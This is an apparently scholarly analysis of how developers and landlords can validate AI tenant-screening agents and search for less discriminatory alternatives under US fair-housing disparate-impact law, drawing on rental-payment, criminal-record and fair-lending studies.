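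*Credit Scores* (2024) reports that conventional credit scores predict whether a person will fall at least 90 days behind on any debt within the next eight quarters. Someone who loses hours at work may stop paying her credit card to keep paying her rent. A low score would have correctly predicted that she would fall behind on a debt, even though her landlord would have lost nothing.

An eviction filing is closer to the landlord's interest, but it also depends on the landlord's patience. *Nonpayment and Eviction in the Rental Housing Market* (Humphries, Nelson and colleagues, 2024) uses payment ledgers for 5,809 tenancies between 2015 and 2019, more than half of them in Chicago. Half of the tenants fell at least a month behind, but landlords started eviction cases against only 24%. Of those who fell a month behind, 39% later repaid everything. Tenants whom landlords never tried to evict accounted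 for 38% of the unpaid rent, so a model that predicts eviction filings would miss much of what landlords lose.

The mismatch is greatest when a voucher pays most of the rent. Suppose a voucher covers $700 of a $1,000 rent. If the tenant pays only 85% of her $300 share, the landlord collects $955. A tenant without a voucher who pays 92% of the rent brings in $920. A credit score may correctly rank the voucher holder as worse at paying bills, even though the landlord collects more from her. The SafeRent plaintiffs made a similar argument, but no court ruled on it.

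In the ledgers, landlords collected 96.7% of the rent from tenants with vouchers and 86.2% from those without. The comparison somewhat favors voucher holders, because Humphries and colleagues assumed that the subsidy always arrived. If vouchers covered 70% of the rent, the unpaid 3.3% would be 11% of the tenants' own share, not much better than the 13.8% that other tenants failed to pay. Most of the difference in rent collected would then come from the voucher, which an ordinary credit score does not include.

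### Arrests and old convictions in the CoreLogic case

In a 2020 pretrial ruling in the District of Connecticut, Judge Bryant considered CoreLogic's justifications for criminal-record screening. CoreLogic argued that CrimSAFE kept tenants safe and protected landlords from liability, and that federal law required or permitted the screening. Landlords of federally assisted housing must reject registered sex offenders and some people previously evicted over drugs, but Mikhail Arroyo was neither. Federal law also lets companies report criminal records, but Bryant held that permission to report a record does not make it a sufficient reason to refuse someone an apartment.

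CoreLogic's statistics did not cover people like Arroyo, whose only record was a pending charge. The company cited federal figures showing that 83% of released prisoners are arrested again within nine years and that 18% of violent victimizations happen in the victim's home. The plaintiffs' own expert agreed that people with one arrest are more likely to have another. Bryant replied that this shows only that whatever leads to arrests tends to persist, which could include a person's race or where they live. Evidence that someone is likely to be arrested again also does not establish that they are likely to harm a neighbor.

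The judge concluded that no reasonable factfinder could find a business justification for rejecting someone solely because of a pending arrest, without knowing the details. She left for trial the question of whether rejecting people over old convictions was justified, because the evidence conflicted. The plaintiffs' expert said that old records do not predict new crimes, but the expert could not say how many years back a landlord should look for each type of offense.

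The case ended on causation, so no court decided whether the old convictions mattered. Bryant's ruling on arrests does not bind other judges. She also relied partly on 2015 HUD guidance, which she found consistent with 2016 advice that HUD has since withdrawn. But CoreLogic's lack of evidence did not depend on HUD's views. A developer whose agent counts a pending charge against applicants would need evidence that CoreLogic did not have.

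### Credit scores, rental debts and eviction filings

The largest published figures come from Experian, which sells the data. Its 2013 white paper *Risk versus reward* covers nearly 755,000 tenants who started leases between 2006 and 2012. Experian counted a lease as a default if it ended with a write-off, a debt collection or an unpaid balance. The default rate was 7.3% overall, 1.6% for tenants with credit scores of at least 700 (on a scale from 501 to 990) and 11.2% for those with lower scores.

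Experian's figures show a large difference in default rates by credit score, which is evidence that scores predict whether renters will pay. An attorney quoted in the National Consumer Law Center's *New Report Examines How Abuse and Bias in Tenant Screening Harm Renters* went too far in saying there was "absolutely no evidence" of this. However, the figures cover only accepted tenants in better-quality buildings, and Experian did not adjust them for income, rent or vouchers. Even among tenants with scores below 700, about 89% did not default, so a cutoff at 700 would turn away roughly eight people who would have paid for every one who would not.

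A tenant's record of paying rent elsewhere was more informative. The default rate was 6.0% for tenants with clean rental histories, 23.2% for those with one earlier rental debt and 35.2% for those with two or more. Even among tenants with clean histories, 15.0% of those with credit scores in the 500s defaulted, compared with 1.8% of those with scores in the 700s. But few applicants have a rental history on file. The law firm Orrick (2022) reported a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau estimate that the credit reporting system held rental payment records for only 1.7% to 2.3% of US renters.

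The evidence on eviction filings is thinner. A filing does not prove a debt, since the landlord can drop the case or lose it. Humphries and colleagues estimated that 85% of the tenants whom landlords tried to evict would have missed rent in at least three of the next twelve months if they had stayed. That suggests most filings reflect serious trouble at the time, but it does not show how the same people pay two years later, in a cheaper apartment or a better job. No published study seems to follow people with old filings into new tenancies. In 2022 the Bureau described tenant background checks as full of "largely unvalidated information", according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Highlights Purported Problems With Tenant Background Checks* (2022).

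### Criminal records and housing outcomes

The best study of criminal records in tenant screening is Warren (2019), *Success in Housing*. It began because Aeon, a nonprofit landlord in Minnesota, could not justify its screening rules. Aeon's chief operating officer said in the Star Tribune's *Aggressive tenant screening creates class of 'unrentables'* that "we are making decisions based on our best guess". Aeon and three other nonprofits pooled their records, and Warren analyzed 10,509 households that lived in their buildings between 2010 and 2017. In 28% of these households, at least one adult had a conviction.

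About 14% of all the households had a bad outcome, usually a lease violation, leaving without notice or not paying rent. Using regression to adjust for age, income, household size and other factors, Warren estimated that 17% of households like those with convictions would have had a bad outcome even without them. Eleven of 15 types of offense made no significant difference. The others added 4 points (fraud), 5 (assault), 6 (property crimes) and 9 (major drug crimes), although the assault and drug results were only weakly significant. How recent the conviction was mattered as well:

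| Conviction | Under 2 years before move-in | 2–5 years | 5–7 years | Over 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felony | 27% | 24% | 19% | 15% |
| Misdemeanor | 22% | 18% | 20% | 18% |

The percentages are estimated rates of bad outcomes. Only the rates for recent misdemeanors and for felonies less than five years old differ significantly from 17%. A rule that looks back 20 years would be hard to defend with these figures. Warren could not adjust for past evictions, employment or addiction, so the effects of recent convictions may be overstated.

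The study also found that households in buildings that required a good recent rental record and no evictions in three years were about 4 percentage points less likely to have a bad outcome than those in buildings reserved for people who had been homeless. Because this compares buildings rather than people's own records, it is weak support for rejecting someone over an eviction filing.

*Assessing Criminal History as a Predictor of Future Housing Success* (Malone, 2009) examined 347 stays in Seattle housing for homeless people, most of whom had a mental illness. About 70% of residents with a criminal record succeeded, meaning they stayed two years or moved somewhere suitable, compared with 74% of those without. The difference was not statistically significant, but the sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14 points worse for people with records to 5 points better.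 These residents also had staff on hand around the clock, unlike most tenants.

Neither study measured harm to neighbors. Johnson, a HUD research official, wrote in *Tenant Screening With Criminal Background Checks* (2022) that landlords had no validated tool for predicting such harm.

### The applicants whose outcomes nobody sees

Outcomes such as rent payment exist only for people whom a landlord accepted. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. Suppose a landlord accepted 600 of 1,000 past applicants and 48 of them defaulted. A developer now runs a new agent on all 1,000 applications:

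| | Landlord accepted (600) | Landlord rejected (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent would accept | 500, of whom 24 defaulted (4.8%) | 100, outcomes unknown |
| Agent would reject | 100, of whom 24 defaulted (24%) | 300, outcomes unknown |

Among tenants with known outcomes, those the agent would reject defaulted five times as often as those it would accept. That comparison covers only a quarter of the agent's rejections, so it supports the criterion less strongly than it appears to. The other 300 people it would reject never had a chance to pay, and the landlord's records are consistent with a default rate of either 5% or 40% among them. The landlord would be right to turn them away at 40%, but at 5% there would be no reason to prefer the people the agent accepts.

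The missing outcomes may also be concentrated in one group. If the landlord accepted 90 of the 300 Black applicants and 510 of the 700 white applicants, the developer has outcomes for only 30% of the Black applicants, compared with 73% of the white applicants. The developer then has the least evidence about the people whose exclusion the landlord has to justify.

People accepted despite a bad record are probably not typical of everyone who has one. A manager who rented to someone with a recent felony may have had a good reference from a parole officer. Warren acknowledges that this could make convictions look less risky than they are, but thinks the missing data on addiction and past evictions matters more. Malone's study largely avoids the problem because the Seattle program did not exclude people for having criminal records.

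### What a bad tenancy costs

The losses landlords try to avoid are considerable. In the ledgers, tenants who faced eviction owed an average of $3,229 when they left, and their apartments stood empty for an average of 2.4 months. Humphries and colleagues estimated that an eviction case costs the landlord another two to three months' rent, including hassle as well as legal fees. At these tenants' average rent of $871, the total is $7,000 to $8,000, although an apartment may stand empty after any tenant leaves. About 3% of tenants never paid any rent, and landlords took an average of four months to start evicting them.

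It is harder to put a dollar value on safety. CoreLogic argued that judges should not rely on statistics alone, because some crimes are rare but devastating and a landlord who never checked might be liable. Warren could not study arson or major sex crimes, partly because most of the buildings did not accept people convicted of them. CoreLogic's argument is strong when the offense resembles the harm the landlord fears, as with arson, but it does not justify rejecting someone for shoplifting.

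### Ways to validate an agent before release

The cheapest method is to run the agent on a landlord's old applications and compare its decisions with the payment records. The developer has to remove anything dated after the application from the agent's input, and should count all the money the landlord received, including subsidies. The developer needs about 430 tenancies in each of the two groups to distinguish a default rate of 5% from one of 10% with 80% power. A small landlord might not have that many in a decade, and the payment records would still exclude rejected applicants.

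A trial period can fill in some of the missing outcomes. Staff choose tenants as before while the agent rates the same applicants without anyone seeing its ratings. Some of the people it would have rejected will move in, and the developer can see whether they pay. The main drawback is delay, since tenancies in the ledgers lasted 15 months on average and the vendor may have replaced the model by then.

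To learn about people whom both the staff and the agent would reject, the landlord has to accept some of them. It could, for example, draw lots to accept 100 applicants who scored just below the threshold. If 20 of them defaulted instead of the usual five, the 15 extra defaults would cost about $30,000 at Experian's average write-off of just over $2,000, or more than $100,000 if every one ended in eviction. The estimated default rate would also be imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 28%, and would apply only to applicants near the threshold.

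Such an experiment would also harm some tenants. SIEPR's *Regulating evictions*, a policy brief by one of the ledger study's authors, cites evidence that an eviction judgment lowers people's income and makes borrowing harder. A landlord who runs the experiment should be ready to offer help with missed rent and exclude applicants who pose a credible danger to others.

### Consistent rules and personal discretion

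Landlords can also argue that software treats people more consistently than staff do. CoreLogic advertised the removal of "human bias or judgment" as a benefit of CrimSAFE. There is good reason to distrust staff discretion. Johnson cites tests in which white women posing as applicants with criminal records received better treatment than similar Black women, and others in which landlords mentioned background checks selectively to Black testers.

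But consistency alone does not justify a criterion, because a landlord can apply an unnecessary rule to everyone. Duke Power did this with its aptitude tests. The court in Bryant left for trial whether CrimSAFE reduced bias. The consistency argument is even weaker for an agent that interprets words like "stable" for itself and may give different answers to the same file. A landlord who relies on this argument should be able to show, from repeated runs, that the agent is consistent.

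### Why an agent's explanations are weak evidence

An agent can write a plausible reason for every rejection, such as that irregular deposits suggest the applicant will struggle to pay rent. But the stated reason may not have determined the decision, as the résumé audit by Karvonen and Marks showed. Even an accurate explanation would show only that the agent penalized irregular deposits, not that people with irregular deposits miss rent.

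A developer can check a stated reason in the same way as the money-order rule, by changing only the detail the agent cited. For example, the developer could take 200 rejected files in which the agent cited irregular deposits, make the deposits regular, and run the files again alongside unaltered copies. If 120 of the altered files and 10 of the unaltered ones now pass, the deposits clearly mattered. If only 14 and 10 pass, the landlord would be defending a criterion that the agent hardly used. Even when the reason passes this test, the developer still has to show from past tenancies that irregular deposits predict unpaid rent.

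Language models can also give the wrong weight to useful facts. In the study by Lee and colleagues, a Llama model with no extra training correctly predicted the housing placements of 33% of homeless clients. When the prompt emphasized each client's best previous placement, accuracy rose to 62%, about the same as a conventional model's. The test was small and did not involve rent, but it suggests that a model may give too little weight to the most predictive fact in a file unless the prompt emphasizes it.

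The developer can avoid this problem by limiting the agent to extracting facts, such as income and months of missed rent, and entering them on a fixed form. The decision then comes from a formula that the developer has tested on past tenancies. The landlord can defend each factor with data, and an applicant can dispute a wrong entry. The landlord loses some of the agent's flexibility, and the developer still has to check whether the agent misreads some groups' documents more often than others'.

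## What counts as a less discriminatory alternative

A landlord who has justified a screening criterion can still lose at step three if the plaintiff proves that another practice would serve the same interest with a smaller disparate impact. For a landlord who uses a screening agent, that practice may be another version of the same agent, with different instructions, records or underlying model, though it need not be software. A developer can build and test many versions before release. Whether one of them counts as a less discriminatory alternative (LDA) depends on how well it has to perform and which applicants its performance is measured on.

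### Model multiplicity

Companies can often reduce disparity without losing accuracy, though they often assume they can't. This is possible because many models can be about equally accurate and still decide differently about individuals and groups, which researchers call model multiplicity.

Suppose 100 white and 100 Black people apply to a landlord, and 80 of the white applicants and 70 of the Black applicants would pay their rent reliably. Two models each make 30 mistakes, so both are 85% accurate:

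| Model | Group | Reliable payers rejected | Unreliable payers accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | White | 6 | 8 | 82 |
| A | Black | 14 | 2 | 58 |
| B | White | 12 | 4 | 72 |
| B | Black | 8 | 6 | 68 |

Either model gives the landlord 140 tenants, ten of whom won't pay reliably. But the selection-rate gap is 24 points with model A and 4 points with model B. A developer who compared only accuracy would have no reason to prefer model B.

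*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) shows that when researchers retrained models on small samples from several real datasets, the selection-rate gap often varied much more than the accuracy did. In the small study of homeless clients by Lee and colleagues, adding caseworkers' notes made a model's errors more even across groups with almost no loss of accuracy. This hints at the same pattern, although the study did not compare selection rates. Nobody seems to have published a comparable measurement for a tenant-screening agent.

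Multiplicity does not guarantee a large improvement. A model that makes few mistakes has few to redistribute, and nobody knows in advance which change to a model will narrow the gap most.

### The argument for a duty to search

Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that multiplicity changes what a defendant should have to prove at step two. HUD's rule requires a practice to be "necessary" to a legitimate interest. If the landlord could have obtained model B with reasonable effort, and it works as well as model A, then model A was not necessary. A company whose model has a disparate impact should therefore have to show that, before using the model, it made a reasonable search for a better one.

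Black and colleagues argue on practical grounds that developers already build and compare many versions of a model to find an accurate one, so comparing selection rates at the same time adds little work. A rejected applicant, by contrast, usually has neither the model nor the data. They cite Upstart, an online lender that let an independent monitor examine its model for racial disparities. Even with the company's cooperation, the monitor took most of two years to identify workable alternatives, and Upstart changed its model before the monitor could recommend one.

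Plaintiffs may know even less. Chien and colleagues describe a 2022 class action alleging that State Farm's software subjected Black homeowners' insurance claims to extra scrutiny. The plaintiffs raised the question of whether an equally valid alternative model was available but did not propose one.

Under the proposed duty, a company would have to measure its model's disparities, look for alternatives, and record why it stopped looking. It could not use money already spent on the first model as an excuse, and it would have to spend more on the search if the disparity was severe. If it found a less discriminatory model and didn't use it, a plaintiff could use that model as evidence.

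In *Robinson v. Lorillard Corp.* (1971), an employment case, the Fourth Circuit held that a practice was not a business necessity if an acceptable alternative would work equally well with less racial impact. The Third Circuit put a similar burden on housing defendants in *Resident Advisory Board v. Rizzo* (1977), as the Second Circuit later did in *Huntington*.

But in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), another employment case, the Supreme Court said the alternative was for "the complaining party to show", and lower courts adopted this as the third step. Black and colleagues reply that *Albemarle* did not expressly overrule the earlier approach. They also note that federal guidelines from 1978 still made a reasonable search for alternatives part of validating a hiring test.

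### Objections to the duty

HUD explained in 2013 that making the plaintiff prove an alternative did not require either party "to prove a negative". A landlord who had to show that no better model existed would have to prove a negative. Even if the landlord had tried 500 versions, the plaintiff could still suggest another.

The proposed duty avoids much of this difficulty because it requires only a *reasonable* search, but a company would not know how much searching was enough until a court decided. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) offers a partial solution for linear models, which add up weighted factors. Its optimization method can, in principle, show that no better linear model exists for a given dataset. The method cannot do this for an agent that reads whole documents.

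The structure of HUD's rule is a more serious obstacle. If "necessary" at step two already meant that no good alternative existed, step three would be almost redundant. Black and colleagues would keep step three for alternatives that a reasonable search had missed. They acknowledge that HUD would probably have to amend its rule to adopt their proposal, but HUD is instead trying to repeal the rule.

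Federal support for the idea has also weakened in lending. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2024), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in its fair lending report for 2023 that lenders had to develop a process for considering "a range of less discriminatory models". The Bureau has since removed disparate impact from its lending regulation. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Kim, who argues for the duty, and her coauthors concede that courts have not broadly adopted their reading of step two.

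The duty to search is therefore a proposal, not settled housing law. A developer still has good reason to search before release, because a plaintiff who finds a better version of the agent can win at step three even if the developer had no duty to look for it.

### Why good results on past data are not enough

A plaintiff's model may not be a less discriminatory alternative even if it is as accurate as the landlord's on old tenancies and has a smaller selection-rate gap among last year's applicants. A plaintiff might use two datasets because only the old tenancies have known outcomes. However, Laufer and colleagues prove that, if no two applicants are identical, a rule can be perfectly accurate on one dataset and have no gap on another.

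The proof uses a rule that contains a list of the old tenants and a list of last year's applicants. It accepts exactly those old tenants who paid and all of last year's applicants. The rule is therefore 100% accurate on the old tenancies, and each group's selection rate last year is 100%, but it is useless to a landlord because it gives no way to assess the next applicant.

A court would reject such an absurd rule, but there is no clear line between memorizing data and learning from it. A nearest-neighbor model treats each applicant like the most similar person in its records. It is perfectly accurate on those records because each past tenant's closest match is their own record. A large neural network can also memorize its training data.

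Developers usually detect this problem by setting aside some data and testing the finished model on it. This test isn't possible in court if the plaintiff has already used all the available data to find the alternative. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory alternative by its expected performance on future applicants. A candidate model qualifies if one can reasonably project that it will be at least as accurate as the original and have a significantly smaller selection-rate gap.

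Whether a projection is reasonable depends partly on how the two models differ. If both are of the same type, such as small decision trees built from the same records, a court can usually compare their results on representative data. This comparison is less reliable if the landlord chose a simple formula because it had only a few hundred past tenancies, and the plaintiff proposes a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers. The network may score better on those tenancies because it has memorized them. An agent with one reworded instruction is probably closer to the first case, and one the plaintiff has retrained on the landlord's files is closer to the second.

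This definition is narrower than the law in two ways. It requires equal accuracy, which HUD's current wording does not. It also assumes that both models predict the same outcome, though Laufer and colleagues recognize that a plaintiff could challenge the choice of outcome. Changing the predicted outcome can reduce a disparity without any new data. Black and colleagues cite tax-audit models whose disparities shrank when the models predicted how much money an audit would recover instead of whether a return was fraudulent. Similarly, an agent could predict how much rent a landlord would lose instead of whether an applicant would face an eviction filing.

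### What each side knows before and after release

Before release, the developer has only test data. A plaintiff who sues a year later may obtain both that data and the records of everyone who has applied since. Suppose a developer finds that two versions of an agent, A and B, are equally accurate and both have a gap of 10 points. It chooses A. Among the first year's real applicants, A has a gap of 13 points, and the plaintiff shows that B's would have been 8. The plaintiff can now present B as an alternative, although the developer had no way of knowing B was better.

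Laufer and colleagues argue that the right data depends on the purpose of the comparison. A court should use only data available before release if it is deciding whether the developer did something wrong or wants to encourage other developers to search for less discriminatory alternatives. It should use all available data if it is deciding which agent the landlord should use from now on. The landlord might therefore switch to B but pay nothing to people A rejected.

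That outcome would be fair to the developer but fits poorly with disparate-impact law, which does not depend on fault. HUD's rule requires proof that another practice "could" serve the landlord's interests, not that the landlord could have identified it earlier. A person whom A turned away suffers the same harm either way. No court seems to have decided the question for a screening model.

### D-hacking

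The plaintiff's comparison has another weakness if B is only one of many versions the plaintiff tried. Suppose 20 versions all have a true gap of 10 points, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the errors are independent, the smallest measured gap will average about 4.4 points, but choosing that version would still leave a 10-point gap among future applicants. In practice, all the versions are tested on the same people, so their errors partly move together and the smallest measured gap usually understates the true gap by less.

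*D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) calls this discrimination-hacking, or D-hacking, by analogy with p-hacking, in which researchers rerun an analysis until a result looks statistically significant. A developer can do it deliberately, to make an agent look fair, or accidentally, by testing many versions and keeping the one with the smallest gap.

They demonstrated the problem by training four types of model to approve loans at similar rates for men and women. They randomly split each dataset into training and test data ten times. On mortgage data from Boston, logistic regression did worst, with an average gap of 20.1 points, compared with 9.0 to 10.6 for the other types. But on its best split, its gap was only 6.7 points, while the others had gaps of 8.4 to 12.8. Someone who reported only that split could have presented logistic regression as the best type. On a German credit dataset,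 its gap averaged 9.2 points but fell to 0.8 on one split.

A test can also mislead if its applicants come from a different place than the people the agent will screen. A logistic regression model trained and tested on mortgages from Boston's central county had a gap of 8.7 points. On mortgages from a more rural part of greater Boston, the same model had a gap of 30.6 points. These results are for sex in lending, not race in rental screening.

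Black, Gillis and Hall recommend treating a claim of fairness as skeptically as a claim of accuracy. The developer should report results across many data splits with confidence intervals, commit to a testing plan in advance, and keep a record of every analysis. A plaintiff who proposes an alternative should have to do the same.

### When accuracy makes a gap unavoidable

A landlord might argue that some disparity is inevitable if one group pays rent more reliably than another. This is true for a perfectly accurate rule, which would accept everyone who pays and nobody else. Laufer and colleagues calculate how accurate a rule must be for this argument to hold.

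They measure how useful a rule is to the firm by its utility:

U = TPR − λ × FPR

For a landlord, the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of reliable payers whom the rule accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of unreliable payers whom it accepts. λ (lambda) sets how heavily FPR counts against TPR. A perfect rule has a utility of 1, and accepting everyone has a utility of 0 when λ = 1.

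Their Theorem 1 concerns two groups of sizes n₁ and n₂. Each group's base rate, BR₁ or BR₂, is the share of its members who would pay reliably, and group 1 has the higher rate. Across both groups, n₊ people would pay reliably and n₋ would not. The threshold is:

U* = 1 − min[n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋] × (BR₁ − BR₂)

The landlord's rule can be replaced by one with no selection-rate gap and at least as much utility if and only if its utility is U* or less. The theorem allows rules that decide some cases by lottery.

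Suppose 800 white and 400 Black people apply, with base rates of 85% and 75%, and λ is 1. Then 680 white and 300 Black applicants would pay reliably, so n₊ is 980 and n₋ is 220. The two terms in brackets are 800/980, or about 0.816, and 400/220, or about 1.818. The smaller one gives a threshold of 1 − 0.816 × 0.10, or about 0.918.

The perfect rule accepts 85% of white applicants and 75% of Black applicants. There are two efficient ways to close this 10-point gap. Rejecting 80 of the reliable white payers lowers the white selection rate to 75% and the true-positive rate to 900/980, which gives a utility of 0.918. Accepting 40 of the unreliable Black payers instead raises the Black selection rate to 85% and the false-positive rate to 40/220, which gives a utility of 0.818. With λ = 1, accepting one unreliable payer reduces utility as much as rejecting about 4.5 reliable ones, so the first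 method loses less utility. The second would lose less if λ were below about 0.45.

Few real screening rules would reach the utility threshold of 0.918. Suppose an agent accepts 560 of the white applicants and 220 of the Black applicants, and 730 of those 780 people pay reliably. Its true-positive rate is 730/980, its false-positive rate is 50/220, and its utility is about 0.52. Even rules above the threshold can often be improved. For a rule with a utility of 0.96, the smallest possible gap is about 5 points, half that of the perfect rule.

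The theorem shows that different base rates don't make the landlord's gap unavoidable, but it does not supply a usable alternative. Applying the zero-gap rule in the proof requires knowing which applicants will pay and rejecting 80 reliable white payers because of their race. No model can predict exactly who will pay from an application, and rejecting people because of their race would be disparate treatment. Because of selective labels, the landlord may not know the base rates either. A plaintiff must still find a model that works with the information a landlord has.

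### Why the best alternative is hard to find and a good one is not

A company might also object that finding the least discriminatory model would take too much computing. Laufer and colleagues analyze a simplified case in which applicants fall into a limited number of types, and the company knows how common each type is in each group and how likely it is to pay. A rule is a list of types to accept. Accepting a type adds to or subtracts from the gap between the groups and changes the rule's utility. The company has to find a list with a smaller gap than its current rule and at least as much utility.

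With 40 types, there are about 1.1 trillion possible lists. Laufer and colleagues prove that deciding whether a better list exists is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed list, but no known method can quickly find a better one in every case. Their proof shows that a method that always solved this problem efficiently could also solve subset-sum, the standard hard problem of deciding whether some of the whole numbers in a set add up to zero.

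The difficulty largely disappears if small differences don't matter. Suppose the company rounds each type's effect on the gap to the nearest hundredth of a percentage point. Many lists then have the same total effect, and the company needs to keep only the most useful list for each total. It can work through the 40 types one at a time, tracking at most about 20,000 totals. The rounding errors add up to at most 0.2 points for any list, so the result is within 0.4 points of the smallest achievable gap. In simulations by Laufer and colleagues, a similar approximation usually found an alternative when one existed, while the time needed for an exact answer grew rapidly.

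Computational difficulty is therefore a fair excuse for missing an alternative that would narrow the gap by a tenth of a point, but not for missing one that would narrow it by ten points. The excuse is harder to dismiss for a screening agent than in the simplified case, because real applications do not come in 40 known types and the company has to estimate their risks from limited data.

### How close in performance an alternative must be

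The legal wording varies. HUD declined to require that an alternative be "equally effective", partly because many housing practices are hard to measure. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) found that lending regulators had used "equally effective", "approximately equally effective" and "serve the same purpose" at different times. None of these phrases specifies how much accuracy a developer may give up for a fairer model.

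Three informal tests recur among lenders, according to Gillis and colleagues. An alternative may qualify if its performance is within one or two percentage points of the current model's, if it falls within the confidence interval for the current model's performance, or if it is better than an earlier version the company used. Suppose an agent correctly predicts the outcomes of 85% of 1,200 past tenancies, and the version before it managed 82%:

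| Test | Alternative B: 83.5% accurate, gap 5 points smaller | Alternative C: 82.5% accurate, gap 9 points smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 point | Fails | Fails |
| Within 2 points | Passes | Fails |
| Within the 95% confidence interval, 83% to 87% | Passes | Fails |
| Better than the previous version | Passes | Passes |

The confidence-interval test makes it easier for a worse alternative to qualify when the developer has less evidence about the agent's accuracy. If the developer had only 120 past tenancies, the interval would run from about 79% to 91%, and both alternatives would pass. The test is reasonable when the developer has plenty of data, but with little data the result mostly reflects uncertainty about the agent's accuracy.

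Upstart and its monitor disagreed over such a test. The monitor reasoned that an alternative model served the same purpose if its performance fell within the range of uncertainty around the original's. Upstart declined to adopt the alternative, saying it "would unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models." Black, Koepke and colleagues report that the two never agreed on a method.

Such disputes are common inside financial companies. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and others involved in fair lending. Some companies built thousands of candidate models and, from those that performed within 1–2% of the best, chose the one with the smallest disparity. But companies improvised most decisions about how much performance loss to tolerate, and business executives usually had the final say.

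Many modeling teams refused to give up any performance. One interviewee described modelers who rejected an alternative that scored 0.49 instead of 0.50 on a measure of how well a model separates defaulters from other borrowers. Another had heard modelers argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen good borrower above a randomly chosen defaulter, so a change that small would affect the order of one pair in a million.

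A fixed tolerance also ignores how much fairer the alternative is. In simulations by Gillis and colleagues, a limit of one point of lost accuracy allowed a model that narrowed the gap by only 0.75 points. On the German credit data, a limit of two points excluded models that nearly eliminated the disparity but lost 4.5 points of accuracy. Consumer-protection law against unfair practices, which weighs harms against benefits, might favor the larger improvement. Under disparate-impact law, however, the test is whether the alternative still meets the business's needs.

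A landlord can make the tolerance less arbitrary by stating it in dollars instead of points of accuracy. Suppose an alternative would lead to five more defaults a year among 500 tenants. At Experian's average write-off of about $2,000, those defaults would cost $10,000. If all five ended in eviction, they could cost up to $40,000, based on the ledgers that Humphries and colleagues studied. The average rent in those ledgers was $871 a month. At that rent, 500 tenants would owe about $5.2 million a year, so even $40,000 is less than 1% of the rent. A court could still find that the landlord needs the money.

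The landlord's conduct may also show how much accuracy it needs. Interviewees in *The Fair Lending Model* complained that companies let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, then refused to accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity. Similarly, if a screening agent's accuracy varies between 84% and 86% when the developer reruns the same files, a landlord who uses it anyway will struggle to justify rejecting a fairer version for being half a point less accurate.

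## Searching for an alternative and deciding when to stop

A developer can always build another version of a screening model, and the next one might have a smaller selection-rate gap. Companies therefore worry that a search for less discriminatory alternatives would never end. A financial services blog quoted in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* objected in 2022 that "no constraints or limits on this search have been proposed". Researchers have since developed a rule for when to stop one kind of search. Most of the evidence concerns models that use a table of facts to predict an outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay, and only some of it applies to an agent that reads whole documents.

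### Four ways to search

The simplest method is to train the same kind of model repeatedly with small random changes and keep the least discriminatory result:

1. Split the past tenancies into training, evaluation and test records.
2. Draw a random sample of the training records, allowing repeats, and train a model on it.
3. Discard the model if it is too inaccurate for the landlord's needs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then choose the model with the smallest gap on the evaluation records.
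5. Measure the chosen model's gap on the test records, which played no part in the choice.

A developer who skipped the last step and reported the gap from step 4 would be D-hacking, even if by accident.

A second method is to change the model's inputs. The developer can remove one, such as old eviction filings, or replace one, such as a credit score, with a more direct measure of what the landlord cares about, such as a year of rent payments. After each change, the developer retrains the model and measures its accuracy and its gap. With 30 possible inputs there are more than a billion combinations, so the developer needs an optimization program to pick the promising ones.

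The third method puts fairness into the training itself. Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest prediction error. The developer can instead minimize

prediction error + w × selection-rate gap

where w sets how much the gap counts. Suppose model A has an error of 0.40 and a gap of 0.15, and model B has an error of 0.41 and a gap of 0.05. With w at 0, training prefers A. With w at 0.2, the totals are 0.43 and 0.42, so it prefers B. The developer trains a series of models with different values of w and sees how much accuracy each reduction in the gap costs. This requires knowing or estimating the race of the people in the training records, and whether the law allows a developer to use race in this way is a separate question.

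Adding a fairness term does not necessarily make a model less accurate. Gillis and colleagues searched five types of model with different inputs and settings, and also tried three fairness techniques from the Fairlearn software package. They kept 250 to 464 reasonably accurate models for each dataset, and some of the most accurate came from the fairness techniques. They suggest that looking for small disparities can lead developers to search more thoroughly.

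The fourth method is the exact search that Gillis, Meursault and Ustun developed for linear models. It is a mixed-integer program, a problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, such as accept (1) or reject (0), and others can take any value, such as the weights. The program searches for the weights with the smallest disparity, subject to limits on how many good applicants the model rejects and how many bad ones it accepts. A solver can rule out large groups of weights at once. According to *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), the search settles whether a better linear model exists, but a different kind of model might still do better, as might another linear model on next year's applicants.

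### What survived on unseen data

Laufer and colleagues tested the first method on two public datasets, without the accuracy check in step 3. The larger, Adult, uses US census records to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. For each type of model, they trained 10,000 versions, took a random sample of up to 100, picked the one with the smallest gap on the evaluation records, and measured its gap on the test records. They repeated the sampling 2,000 times.

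The searches on Adult narrowed the gap on unseen data, compared with the average model in the same draw. They also measured utility, on a scale where 1 is a perfect rule:

| Type of model | Change in gap | Change in utility | How often the chosen model was really the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | −4.5 points | −0.011 (not significant) | 73% |
| Logistic regression | −1.7 points | −0.019 | 64% |
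| Random forest, resampled records | −1.0 points | +0.012 | 37% |
| Random forest, new random seed | −0.6 points | +0.013 | 30% |

The random forests became both slightly fairer and slightly more useful. But a one-point improvement would make little difference to a landlord whose screening results show a 15-point gap.

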